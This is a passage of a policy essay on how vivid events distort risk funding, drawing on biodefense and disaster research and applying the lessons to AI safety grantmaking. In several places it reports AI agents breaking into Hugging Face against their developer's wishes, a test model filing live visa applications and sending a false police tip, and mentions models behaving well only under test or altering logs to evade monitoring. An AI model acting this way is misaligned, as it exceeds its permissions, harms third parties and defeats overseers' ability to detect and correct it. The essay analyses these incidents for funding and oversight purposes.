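Strong emotion can also make people ignore probability. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein 2002) cites experiments on electric shocks and arsenic. People wanted about the same payment to accept a painful but harmless shock whether its probability was 1 percent or 100 percent. When researchers vividly described the cancer that arsenic can cause, people would pay about the same to remove arsenic from drinking water even if the risk was ten times larger. *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (Sunstein 2003) argues that terrorists exploit this tendency and that the law often responds to the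 resulting fear.

Anthrax was one of Sunstein's real-world examples. *Fear of Bioterrorism and Implications for Public Health Preparedness* (Dworkin, Ma and Golash, 2003) describes the response in Illinois, far from the cases on the East Coast. From October to December 2001, the state's laboratories tested 1,496 powders, letters and other objects and found no anthrax. The samples included doughnut powder, a frozen dinner and a letter from a married man's lover. About 45 percent arrived in the two weeks after October 29, when the attorney general and the FBI director told Americans to be on "highest alert". The laboratories took staff off other jobs to help, but a backlog still developed.

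The work gave laboratory staff practice with methods they had rarely used and led them to cooperate more closely with the FBI. Public reports of suspicious powder may also help catch a real attack early. But Dworkin and colleagues did not measure the cost of taking staff away from other laboratory work.

Individual psychology doesn't fully explain reactions like this. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) argue in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, which Slovic co-wrote, that social and cultural influences also help turn some risks that experts consider minor into major public concerns. In Illinois, the government's warning probably added to the fear.

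### What voters reward

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra studied whether voters reward presidents for disaster spending. They compared federal spending with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 in almost all of the country's 3,141 counties. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings, so a county's usual politics should not explain the results.

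Voters rewarded relief after disasters. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. Each additional vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on votes. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

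Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 spent on preparedness prevented an average of about $15 of future damage, though the margin of error in their regression implies a range of about $3 to $27. The next project would probably prevent less damage if the government had already chosen the most urgent ones. Still, even a $3 return would make preparedness look badly underfunded.

The attacks of 2001 seem to have made this worse. Spending on natural disaster preparedness fell by two-thirds, from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election. Healy and Malhotra attribute the fall to a shift in priorities toward terrorism. If their count includes grants to fire departments, most of which were related to terrorism, total preparedness spending doubled from $1.75 to $3.55 per person. Some of the firefighting equipment would also have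 helped in natural disasters, so the real loss was probably smaller.

Voters may have rewarded relief mainly because they liked receiving money, rather than because of salience. Only payments to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, won votes. Relief that paid for shared needs, such as clearing debris, did not, even though it followed the same disasters.

Surveys are mixed on what people want. According to Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021), Bechtel and Mannino surveyed more than 2,500 Americans and found that those who had lived through more disasters were no more willing to pay for preparedness. But the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of a 2022 study, reports that voters value preparedness more than legislators tend to think. This is compatible with the election results, because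 people can support flood control in a survey and still not know, when they vote, whether the president funded any, since levees that hold rarely make the news.

### News coverage and disaster aid

Severe disasters attract both news coverage and government aid, so the effect of coverage on aid is hard to measure. Eisensee and Strömberg, in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, solved this by looking for events that reduce coverage of a disaster without changing the disaster. The Olympic Games, for example, fill the evening news but don't affect how many people die in a flood abroad. They also measured how much time the networks gave their top three stories, as an indicator of how much other news was competing for attention.

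"News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief" examined 5,212 natural disasters in other countries from 1968 to 2002. The US foreign disaster office sent aid to 19 percent of them, and the television networks covered roughly 10 percent. Disasters during the Olympics were about five or six percentage points less likely to receive aid. A disaster during the Games had to kill three times as many people as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of aid, and a disaster at the busiest time for news had to kill nearly six times as many as one at the quietest.

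News coverage mattered most in borderline cases. It raised the average disaster's chance of aid by at most 16 percentage points, because the worst disasters receive aid anyway and many small ones never do. For disasters that the networks would cover only when there was little other news, the estimated increase was around 70 points, with a wide margin of error. At a grantmaker, news would similarly be most likely to change decisions about projects close to the minimum standard for funding.

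These results show which disasters received any help, but they are weaker evidence of how large the budgets were. Until 2002, an ambassador who declared a disaster could initially release at most $25,000, although larger amounts could follow.

News coverage also favors sudden events. Eisensee and Strömberg calculated that a food shortage had to kill almost 39,000 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of coverage. Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a similar pattern in 135 million articles published since 2016 by news sources in 123 countries. Earthquakes, accidents and wildfires received much more attention than floods, droughts and extreme temperatures, though deadlier disasters also received more coverage.

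### How much one event should change an estimate

A larger budget after an attack is not necessarily an overreaction, because the attack is also evidence. Suppose analysts expect one attack every 50 years, and are as confident as if they had watched for 50 years and seen one. They can update their estimate with a simple formula:

*new yearly rate = (1 + new attacks) ÷ (50 + new years)*

If an attack happens in the next year, the estimated rate roughly doubles, from 1/50 (0.020) to 2/51 (0.039). A year without an attack would lower it only to 1/51 (0.0196).

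The right change depends on how much the analysts knew beforehand. In the table, they always start by expecting one attack every 50 years, but the amount of evidence behind that estimate varies.

| Evidence behind the first estimate | Rate before | Rate after one attack in the next year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 10 years of observation | 0.020 | 0.109 | 5.5 times |
| Worth 50 years | 0.020 | 0.039 | 2 times |
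| Worth 500 years | 0.020 | 0.022 | 1.1 times |

American analysts had very little evidence about bioterrorism in 2001, so a large revision was defensible.

When the estimated risk of a threat doubles, its budget may rightly more than double. In the earlier allocation formula, with *k* at 0.01 per million dollars, doubling a threat's expected loss adds about $69 million to the best amount to spend on it, provided that the next dollar spent elsewhere does as much good as before. The increase is the same whether the threat was receiving $10 million or $230 million, but the first budget would grow almost eightfold and the second by 30 percent. A large percentage increase may therefore mean only that the threat had very little funding to begin with.

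There were other good reasons to spend more after the anthrax letters. The sender was still free, so another attack was more likely in the following months than a long-run average would suggest. The letters also exposed problems that money could help fix, such as mistaken laboratory tests. Much of the cost of a new laboratory or stockpile also comes at the start.

The 2001 anthrax letters justified some kinds of biodefense spending much better than others. They showed that someone could and would send anthrax through the mail. They were weaker evidence about the risk of an attack that could kill thousands, and they revealed almost nothing about whether any enemy had smallpox. The government still began a national smallpox vaccination campaign 15 months later. A funder can guard against this kind of overreaction by writing down which estimate an event has changed, and for which threat, before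 increasing a budget.

### The cost of a mistaken probability

Misjudging a probability can be expensive. In the earlier example, a funder had $300 million to divide between a frequent failure that costs $1 billion a year and a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. Suppose the catastrophe's true yearly probability is 0.05 percent, but a vivid event leads the funder to believe it is 0.5 percent. The table shows the cost of this error, and of some errors in the opposite direction, in millions of dollars.

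| True probability | Assumed probability | Spent on catastrophe | Spent on frequent failure | Expected yearly loss | Added by the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.05% | 115 | 185 | 316 | |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 230 | 70 | 549 | 233 |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 230 | 70 | 998 | |
| 0.5% | 0.05% | 115 | 185 | 1,736 | 738 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0 | 300 | 5,050 | 4,052 |

Overestimating the catastrophe's probability misallocates about $115 million and adds about $230 million to the expected yearly loss. Underestimating it by the same factor also misallocates about $115 million, but adds more than three times as much to the expected loss because the neglected threat is large. Ignoring the catastrophe altogether costs about $4 billion a year.

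This is not a reason for funders to inflate their estimates. If they overestimate catastrophes more than about three times as often as they underestimate them, overestimation does more damage in total. Nobody knows how often each error happens. The calculation also assumes, as before, that money reduces both threats equally fast.

### Unfamiliar threats and fading attention

Relying on memorable examples can also lead people to ignore threats that have never occurred. In a 1962 study quoted by Tversky and Kahneman, the geographer Robert Kates called people who managed property on flood plains "very much prisoners of their experience", because they treated recent floods as the worst they needed to prepare for. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener calls the neglect of rare, extreme risks "the tragedy of the uncommons".

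An unprecedented threat can still be vivid if people have seen it in fiction. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that a film in which an accident starts a nuclear war can make viewers think such a war more likely. The many films about robot rebellions could have the same effect for AI. Familiarity with one version of the threat may also make it harder to imagine others, such as a gradual loss of control that no single event reveals.

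Attention also fades faster than the evidence justifies. In the updating example, the estimated rate would take 49 years without another attack to return to 0.020. After 18 years without one, it would still be 0.029, about a quarter below its peak. Over a similar period, from 2002 to early 2020, federal preparedness grants to health departments lost about half their value after inflation. Some decline was reasonable because departments don't need to buy the same equipment every year, but they still have to pay epidemiologists.

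Even a recent disaster may not increase spending on prevention. Healy and Malhotra found that counties with more damage received more relief but no detectable increase in preparedness money. Federal emergency officials told them that the government shifted its attention toward relief partly because criticism after the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew had focused on failures to help victims.

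### The grants that followed the Hugging Face break-in

Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, but most of the available evidence points to other causes for the increase.

Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments had already doubled in 2025, and its staff began a project to speed up grantmaking in the spring of 2026. Redwood Research, which later helped investigate the break-in, had received $36 million the previous November, according to Smith. Coefficient Giving says its work is urgent because many experts now expect transformative AI sooner, partly due to rapid AI progress and the rise of coding agents. It also expects new donors, and wants AI safety organizations to grow now so they can use the additional money well. It mentions the break-in only when describing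 Redwood's work.

Giving to unrelated causes also increased. The Next Web (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to the global health charities that GiveWell recommends. The break-in is very unlikely to explain grants for malaria prevention, but an expected wave of new donations could help explain both increases.

A funder's stated reasons are not conclusive, because people don't always know what influenced them. Smith opened his September interview with Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, by describing the break-in and Redwood's part in the investigation. Berger said the early bets on AI "have aged really well". The episode very likely helped Redwood's reputation inside Coefficient Giving, which had by then recommended another, larger grant for it. One or two grants can also make a monthly total jump. The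 grant to Resolution alone would account for 45 percent of the August total if Coefficient Giving approved it that month.

Approval dates alone would not show whether the break-in caused the increase. Coefficient Giving can approve a large grant in less than two weeks, so staff could have started work on an August grant either before or after the break-in. Internal budgets would be better evidence. If Coefficient Giving already planned in June to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, the break-in probably had little effect on the total. Evidence of a causal link would be stronger if staff had rejected proposals before July and approved them afterward, when nothing but the news had changed. Another sign would be a sudden rise in grants for controlling AI agents without a similar rise in grants for biosecurity or global health.

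Even a proven link between the break-in and the grants would not make the grants a mistake, because the break-in was evidence that agents could cooperate for days against their developer's wishes. A critic who calls the grants an overreaction would have to show that the funder changed its estimates by more than this evidence justified, or funded work on threats that the break-in revealed little about.

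Founders Pledge has linked its AI grants more openly to a recent development, saying that the risks are "no longer hypothetical" because Anthropic's Claude Mythos can break into computer networks by itself. That ability is direct evidence about cyberattacks but much weaker evidence about biological weapons or a loss of human oversight, which Founders Pledge describes as predictions for the next few years.

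### Concern about catastrophe and concern about present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether vivid warnings of extinction make people care less about everyday harms from AI, as they would if people could worry about only so much at once. The three online experiments included 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short summaries, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was, or how serious it would be.

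The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its ability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a smaller amount in the third that could have been chance. Every group in the third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophic ones.

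One result did point toward distraction. In the second experiment, people who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment found no such drop.

These experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, at least for people's opinions right after they read a few headlines. They are much weaker evidence about spending, because a foundation with a fixed budget can't spend more on two threats at once, even if readers can worry more about both.

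Public attention may even favor frequent failures. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, while people worry more when messages describe nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. If they are right, politicians who follow public opinion would put more effort into everyday harms, and preventing catastrophe would depend more on a few private donors.

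## What carries over to an AI safety budget

Lessons from biodefense can help an AI safety donor only where the two fields work similarly, and they differ in several ways that affect a budget.

Federal agencies paid for most US biodefense, and enough of their budgets and contracts were public for GAO and journalists to find mistakes such as the missing masks. AI safety relies on private donors and on companies that publish little about their safety spending. Coefficient Giving expected to supply more than half of what the 13 largest private funders would give in 2026. If it changed its mind about a threat, programs could close without public debate. Coefficient Giving could also correct a mistake in weeks, whereas HHS was still buying anthrax vaccine years after proposing in its own reviews to stockpile less.

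AI also changes faster than the main biodefense threats. Smallpox is the same disease it was in 2001, and HHS could give VaxGen two years to deliver the first doses of its anthrax vaccine. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI goes from automating coding to surpassing the best human experts in 18 months. On that timetable, a two-year contract would finish too late.

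Terrorists can adapt to defenses, and so can people who misuse AI. Safeguards are especially easy to undo in models that anyone can download. Nabi describes a biological AI model whose developers deliberately left viral data out of its training. Within weeks of its release in 2024, users had added the data back. An AI system itself could also adapt in ways that anthrax can't, for example by behaving well only when it detects a test.

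AI safety has one clear advantage over biodefense because its small failures are common enough to study. According to Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, only one bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters, has killed anyone. CGSR (2026), a research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found no good explanation for why biological attacks are so rare when the technical barriers seem low. Biodefense officials therefore can't tell whether their work deters attackers or few people want to attack.

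AI developers see unwanted behavior much more often. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after the practice form it was supposed to fill out failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that in another test, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and Anthropic noticed in late September. Two months is a long time for software that can act thousands of times a day, but it is short compared with biodefense, where the government left its stock of masks low after 2009 and the full consequences became clear only in 2020.

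### Manheim's case against the comparison

David Manheim, who has worked on both biological and AI risk, argues in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* that the differences between the two risks matter more than the similarities. Pathogens attack bodies, which change slowly and are well studied. AI could cause harm through computer systems, courts, governments, infrastructure or the economy, and few of these were built to withstand it. Health officials also have rules for reporting disease and handling dangerous organisms. When Manheim wrote, AI had no comparable standards and no organization to receive reports.

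Some of his details are out of date. He put AI safety funding at a few tens of millions of dollars a year at most, but the 13 private funders expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that cover incident reporting for the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But more money and new laws don't make AI's effects easier to predict.

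One reader objected that whether a comparison is useful depends on the question, since two people may have very similar hearts and very different tastes in movies. Manheim replied that people often compare AI with pathogens carelessly. He accepts that Covid-19 showed the value of acting early against something that grows exponentially, but rejects the claim that governments should regulate AI the way they regulate pathogens. His position is close to the reader's, and both imply that a donor should check each lesson separately.

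Another reader doubted that scientists understand immunity well, since they can't reliably predict whether a new vaccine will trigger an autoimmune reaction. Manheim answered that they at least know how to find out, with laboratory tests and trials, whereas nobody can verify that an AI system is safe without deploying it. He overstates this slightly, because tests before release do find faults, although passing them doesn't prove that a system is safe. This may be the most important difference for a budget, because a donor can check the results of a vaccine grant far more easily than those of a grant for controlling AI.

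The lessons that still hold if Manheim is right are mostly about how institutions spend money, and would apply just as well to earthquake preparedness. The government ordered NIAID to develop an anthrax vaccine and health departments to vaccinate against smallpox but provided no new money at the start, so both took resources from other work. An AI safety institute would probably do the same if a minister ordered it to test for a new danger on its existing budget. The anthrax letters also led to spending on smallpox, though they provided almost no evidence about that threat. Donors could make the same mistake after an AI incident.

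Lessons that depend on how disease works don't carry over to AI safety. The main one is that defenders can wait for a threat to appear and then quickly design a remedy, as scientists did with mRNA vaccines. That worked because the virus attacked a familiar target and left most people alive and free to respond. People who had permanently lost control of an AI system would not have that chance. A stockpile of finished products also makes less sense when the threat changes within months. No spending ratio carries over either, because biodefense had different threats and remedies, and different people paying for ordinary problems.

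Akash Wasil argues for the comparison in *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, published in Georgetown Security Studies Review. He points to the White House office that Congress created to coordinate pandemic policy, and suggests that AI needs similar drills, clear responsibilities and direct access to the president. He asks what the government would do if a test showed that a new model could help design weapons of mass destruction, and worries that officials would have to improvise. He accepts that AI threats are more varied than biological ones and that scientists understand them less well.

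Coordination and planning seem to carry over, but many health departments were unready for the 2014 Ebola scare despite years of drills. A donor who pays for AI drills should also pay someone to check whether agencies fix the problems the drills reveal.

The lessons of biodefense apply directly to AI-assisted biological attacks, because these would affect people and hospitals in the same way as other biological attacks. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, warns that focusing only on AI may distract from basic gaps in biosecurity. One such gap is that health systems often detect an outbreak only after it has begun to spread, according to the Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, which recommends more monitoring of wastewater and air. A donor worried about AI-assisted attacks might therefore do more good by funding wastewater testing than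 by funding another test of a chatbot's biology knowledge.

### How far the division depends on one probability

The best way to divide a budget can depend almost entirely on how likely an AI catastrophe is, and none of these comparisons provides that probability. In the earlier example, a funder divides $300 million between a frequent failure that costs $1 billion a year and a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. These figures and the probabilities below are illustrative.

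Suppose three advisers put the yearly probability of the catastrophe at 0.05, 0.5 and 5 percent. The table shows how the funder should divide the money under each estimate and under their average. The last three columns give the expected yearly loss depending on which adviser is right. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Probability used | Catastrophe | Frequent failure | Loss if 0.05% is right | Loss if 0.5% is right | Loss if 5% is right |
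|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 115 | 185 | 316 | 1,736 | 15,935 |
| 0.5% | 230 | 70 | 549 | 998 | 5,488 |
| 5% | 300 | 0 | 1,025 | 1,249 | 3,489 |
| 1.85% (average) | 296 | 4 | 986 | 1,219 | 3,553 |

Using the average estimate puts almost all the money into work on the catastrophe because the highest estimate dominates the average. If the most skeptical adviser lowered the estimate from 0.05 percent to zero, that work would still get $295 million. If the most worried adviser's estimate were left out, the average would fall to 0.275 percent and the work would get about $201 million.

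Averaging is still the right method for a funder who thinks each adviser is equally likely to be right, because expected loss rises in proportion to probability. Ignoring the 5 percent estimate would be very expensive if it were correct. But the highest estimate strongly affects the average, so the funder needs to know why that adviser chose 5 percent rather than 1 percent. The Delphi panel's estimates don't support a 5 percent chance of losing $1 trillion, because they also cover much smaller losses.

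A funder who didn't trust the average could choose the division that minimizes the worst possible mistake, which would mean spending about $275 million on the catastrophe. The expected loss would then be at most about $500 million a year above the best achievable, whichever adviser was right.

Better forecasts would be the most valuable thing a donor could buy if research could narrow a hundredfold disagreement. But research may not be able to do that for catastrophes that have never happened. If it can't, the donor should look for work that is worth funding under all three estimates.

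### When all-hazards work is the better purchase

All-hazards work is an obvious candidate, because it reduces everyday losses even if the catastrophe is very unlikely. The earlier formula shows how effective it has to be. Let *L₁* and *L₂* be the yearly losses that remain from two threats after current spending. Money reduces both at the same rate *k*. The next $1 million of threat-specific work against the first threat prevents approximately

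*k · L₁*

Suppose an all-hazards program is a fraction *a₁* as effective against the first threat as specialized work, and a fraction *a₂* as effective against the second. The same $1 million then prevents

*k · (a₁ · L₁ + a₂ · L₂)*

If the remaining losses are equal, the all-hazards program is better whenever *a₁ + a₂* is greater than 1. A program that is equally effective against both threats is therefore better if it is more than half as effective as specialized work against each.

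A funder who divides money well will often end up with equal remaining losses from the two threats, because the best division leaves equal losses when *k* is the same for both threats and both receive money. In the 230-to-70 split, about $499 million a year remains from each threat.

If an all-hazards program is 60 percent as effective against each threat as a program dedicated to that threat, the funder in that example should spend about $120 million on the catastrophe alone and the other $180 million on the all-hazards program. The total expected loss would fall from $998 million to about $851 million a year. At 40 percent, the all-hazards program should get nothing. The threshold is higher when one threat is much larger. If the catastrophe has a 5 percent yearly chance and the whole budget already goes to preventing it, its remaining expected loss is about two and a half times that of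 the frequent failure. An all-hazards program would then have to be about 71 percent as effective against each threat to be worth funding.

#### Incident reporting

Current incident reporting systems cover only some threats, although incident reporting sounds like a natural all-hazards program. In October 2026, the federal agencies for technology standards (NIST), electronic intelligence (NSA) and cybersecurity (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for developers that train or test advanced AI agents. The practices cover monitoring, evidence, shutdown, containment and reporting, and build on ordinary cybersecurity standards.

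NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's controls. Fraud that a criminal tells an agent to commit isn't a control incident, so a reporting channel built around this definition could be very useful against loss of control and nearly useless against fraud. If the two fractions were 0.9 and 0.05, they would add up to less than 1, so a funder should judge the channel purely as work against catastrophe.

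In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) want independent reporting to cover open models and the agents that people already use in business. They note that by early 2026 developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools, many for finance and business operations. Including these would make reporting more useful against everyday failures. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also had a wide scope, covering attacks on AI systems, misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions.

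Reports help only if companies file them and other people can learn from them. Merken and Scarcella's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (September 2026) found no broad federal requirement to disclose AI incidents. The following month, the White House's AI task force said that developers must disclose them immediately, but it is still designing the process. California requires a report within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). But state officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

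GovAI, an AI policy research organization, recommends requiring reports of near misses and independent investigations of serious ones. This would be a large improvement, because the anonymized yearly totals that California will publish from 2027 may show that control failures are rising, but not how to prevent them.

#### Evaluation and security

*Evaluation* covers tests with very different uses. The talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* argues for combining work on misuse with work on misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. According to the talk, a person using AI to do harm and an AI system doing the same harm by itself look almost identical after the first step, so a serious technical effort to prevent one will involve much of the same work as preventing the other.

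That is convincing for monitoring, since an alarm that detects an agent copying secret files is useful whoever started the theft. It is less convincing for tests of a model's goals, which matter for misalignment and hardly at all for misuse, and even less convincing for tests that check whether a model invents legal citations. Evaluators can use the same staff, computers and software for all of these, so a donor could treat an evaluation team as all-hazards capacity and most individual tests as threat-specific.

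Computer security probably meets the condition most easily for threats that involve access to systems. Strong controls can stop a criminal from stealing customer records, a foreign government from stealing a model, and an agent from leaving its test environment, but they do little about faulty medical answers. Companies have a commercial reason to pay for much of this work, so a donor should look for the parts they neglect, such as security tools for small developers of open models.

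All-hazards systems can fail against several threats at once. An agent that learned to alter its logs could use that one method to hide cheating, theft and sabotage. Nabi similarly worries that engineered pathogens could evade disease surveillance. A program's effectiveness against everyday failures may therefore be weak evidence of its effectiveness against a capable adversary, and donors can measure only the first with any confidence.

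#### Catastrophe work with no everyday use

Some important work would fail the all-hazards condition even if done well. Research on controlling AI systems far more capable than their human overseers may have no effect on present fraud. The same is true of plans for shutting down an AI that has copied itself to data centers in several countries, and of methods for checking that governments are keeping an agreement to limit AI development. Screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences, which the Belfer Center wants to make universal for orders longer than 50 nucleotides, will not prevent voice-cloning scams.

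As with a smallpox vaccine, the protection these projects offer against the catastrophe has to be worth their whole cost. A donor who always preferred all-hazards work would never fund them.

### What a model of computing power adds

For AI companies, safety research also competes for computing power. In a November 2026 paper, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how a lab divides that power. In the model, the lab starts with 50 percent in capability research (developing stronger models), 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent in services for customers. More safety research therefore means slower progress on capabilities, fewer services or both.

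Gan assumes that danger comes both from having capable models in use and from each step toward stronger ones. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, that reduces all later danger:

*danger per month = (danger from current models + danger per step × speed of progress) × exp(−S)*

This danger accumulates. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a companion paper on competing labs, a 1 percent monthly risk of catastrophe becomes an 11 percent risk over a year.

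In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe over the 18 months is 75 percent if the lab keeps its original division of computing power. Gan then lets a regulator move computing power from customers to safety research, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5 percent of the value of their services. Raising safety research to a constant 14.8 percent of computing power lowers the chance to 58 percent. If most of the same total loss comes at the start, the chance falls to 51 percent. Safety research then begins with more than a third of the computing power and returns to 5 percent halfway through.

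Early research does more good because its results reduce the danger at every later stage. Customers also lose less from cuts made early, when AI models are weaker and the lab has fewer computers. Both points support the recent increase in AI safety grants, if the field can use the money well. The model is a less clear guide for donors because it assumes researchers can start immediately, while a donor may first have to spend a year finding and training them.

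Gan also shows that the cost of safety depends on what it replaces. If capability research uses more than about 64 percent of a lab's computing power, slowing that research is the cheaper way to fund safety in the main scenario. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, though this includes internal use and free users. Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of its research computing went to safety in one week of 2026, which is one of the few public figures on a leading lab's safety spending.

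The model doesn't help a donor choose between threats, because the only catastrophe in it is loss of control. It includes customers who want services, but not whether those services defraud them or give them faulty advice. It also has a single stock of safety knowledge, so the lab never has to choose between research on biological misuse and research on deceptive models.

Gan gets the same answer about who should give up computing power whether the chance of catastrophe starts at 75, 25 or even 5 percent, because with only one threat, a lower probability makes every option less valuable by about the same proportion. When there are two threats, as in the $300 million example, a lower probability changes which threat should get the money.

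The 75 percent figure is an assumption from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and Gan does not present it as an estimate. The model also covers only one lab and assumes that its rivals don't respond. Anyone using it to divide a safety budget would have to represent the danger and stock of knowledge separately for each threat type, and let some research add to more than one stock.

### Funding rules and their costs

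Donors have to allocate money before such a model exists, but they can adopt rules that would have prevented some of the mistakes in biodefense. Each rule has a drawback.

#### A reserve for unpopular threats

A funder could reserve part of its budget for threats that have had no recent publicity and that no one powerful is pushing to address. Such a reserve might have paid for masks after 2009, when the money kept going to purchases that were more urgent or had stronger backing. An AI funder convinced that catastrophe is likely could use the reserve for work on faulty benefits decisions by AI systems, while one that cares mostly about present harms could use it for research on loss of control.

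In the illustrative budget, a funder who believes the 5 percent estimate would spend all $300 million on preventing the catastrophe. Reserving 10 percent for the frequent failure instead adds about $612 million to the expected yearly loss if the 5 percent estimate is right. It reduces the loss by about $172 million if 0.5 percent is right and by about $251 million if 0.05 percent is. If all three estimates are equally likely, the reserve raises the expected loss by an average of about $63 million a year, which is a fairly low price for protection against overconfidence.

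Project BioShield was a kind of reserve for products with no commercial market, but HHS could not find enough good products to buy, and Congress moved much of the money elsewhere. A threat may also be unpopular because nobody has a good idea for reducing it. An AI safety funder should therefore be able to carry unspent reserve money forward, so that staff don't approve weak grants just to use it up.

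#### Expiry dates for threat-specific programs

Under this rule, a program against one named threat would end on a fixed date unless the funder found new reasons to continue it. HHS bought anthrax vaccine in years when nobody completed the usual reviews. With an expiry date, officials would at least have had to compare buying more vaccine with the alternatives. The case for expiry dates is stronger in AI, because a test written for one generation of models may be useless for the next.

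But short commitments discourage people from building anything that takes years, and health departments had to lay off epidemiologists when their early grants ended. Researchers may also leave if they have to justify their whole field every 18 months. A donor could reduce these problems by setting expiry dates for particular tests, filters and purchases while giving research groups longer funding.

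Reviewers deciding whether to end a program should ask whether the threat has changed and whether a better remedy exists. They should not treat a few quiet years as a reason to end it.

#### Money for underlying capacity

Biodefense money seems to have been most widely useful when it paid for laboratories, epidemiologists and communication systems. The AI equivalents include evaluators, investigators, secure storage for incident records, and grantmakers who can judge small projects. A donor who is unsure which threat will matter most has a good reason to pay for these.

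Capacity can be hard to evaluate, however, as it was with the federal preparedness grants. Outside money may also replace someone else's spending, as when Ohio used a bioterrorism grant to rehire staff it had laid off. If charities pay for basic safety testing, AI companies may do less of their own. A donor could require a company to maintain its safety budget, but this would be hard to check when companies don't publish comparable figures.

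Better tools for studying AI models can also help companies build stronger ones, a problem that public health laboratories mostly don't have. In Gan's model, a regulator gains more from knowing whether safety research speeds up capability research than from knowing whether it is unusually unproductive. Before paying for general research tools, a donor should ask whether they would speed up capability research.

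#### Published estimates before and after an incident

The last rule would require a funder to publish its estimates of each major threat's probability and size, and of what its grants will achieve. After an incident, the funder would publish revised estimates and explain the changes. HHS was far more confident in VaxGen's anthrax vaccine than VaxGen was. If both had published their estimates in 2004, someone would probably have asked about the difference before HHS signed the contract.

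Publishing each adviser's estimate as well as the average would show when the budget depends heavily on one high estimate. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, a funder might have raised its estimate of how likely agents are to work together against their developers' controls, but left its estimate for AI-assisted fraud unchanged. With these estimates published, readers could judge whether the next round of grants matched the evidence.

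The main drawback is that this takes staff time, which is already scarce at Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation. Detailed estimates can also be expensive and have little effect, as with the DHS risk assessments, which few of the department's response plans used directly. Publishing the estimates may make guesses look more precise than they are, and applicants may adjust their proposals to fit the published numbers.

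Hoefer notes that companies also take a legal risk when they report incidents, because a candid account of what failed, and when engineers knew about it, could help someone sue or prosecute them. GovAI suggests trying out legal protection for early and honest reports. That could produce better evidence, but it should not prevent people harmed by a company from claiming compensation. Donors have much less to fear from their own estimates, and could start with a page or two for each of their largest grants.
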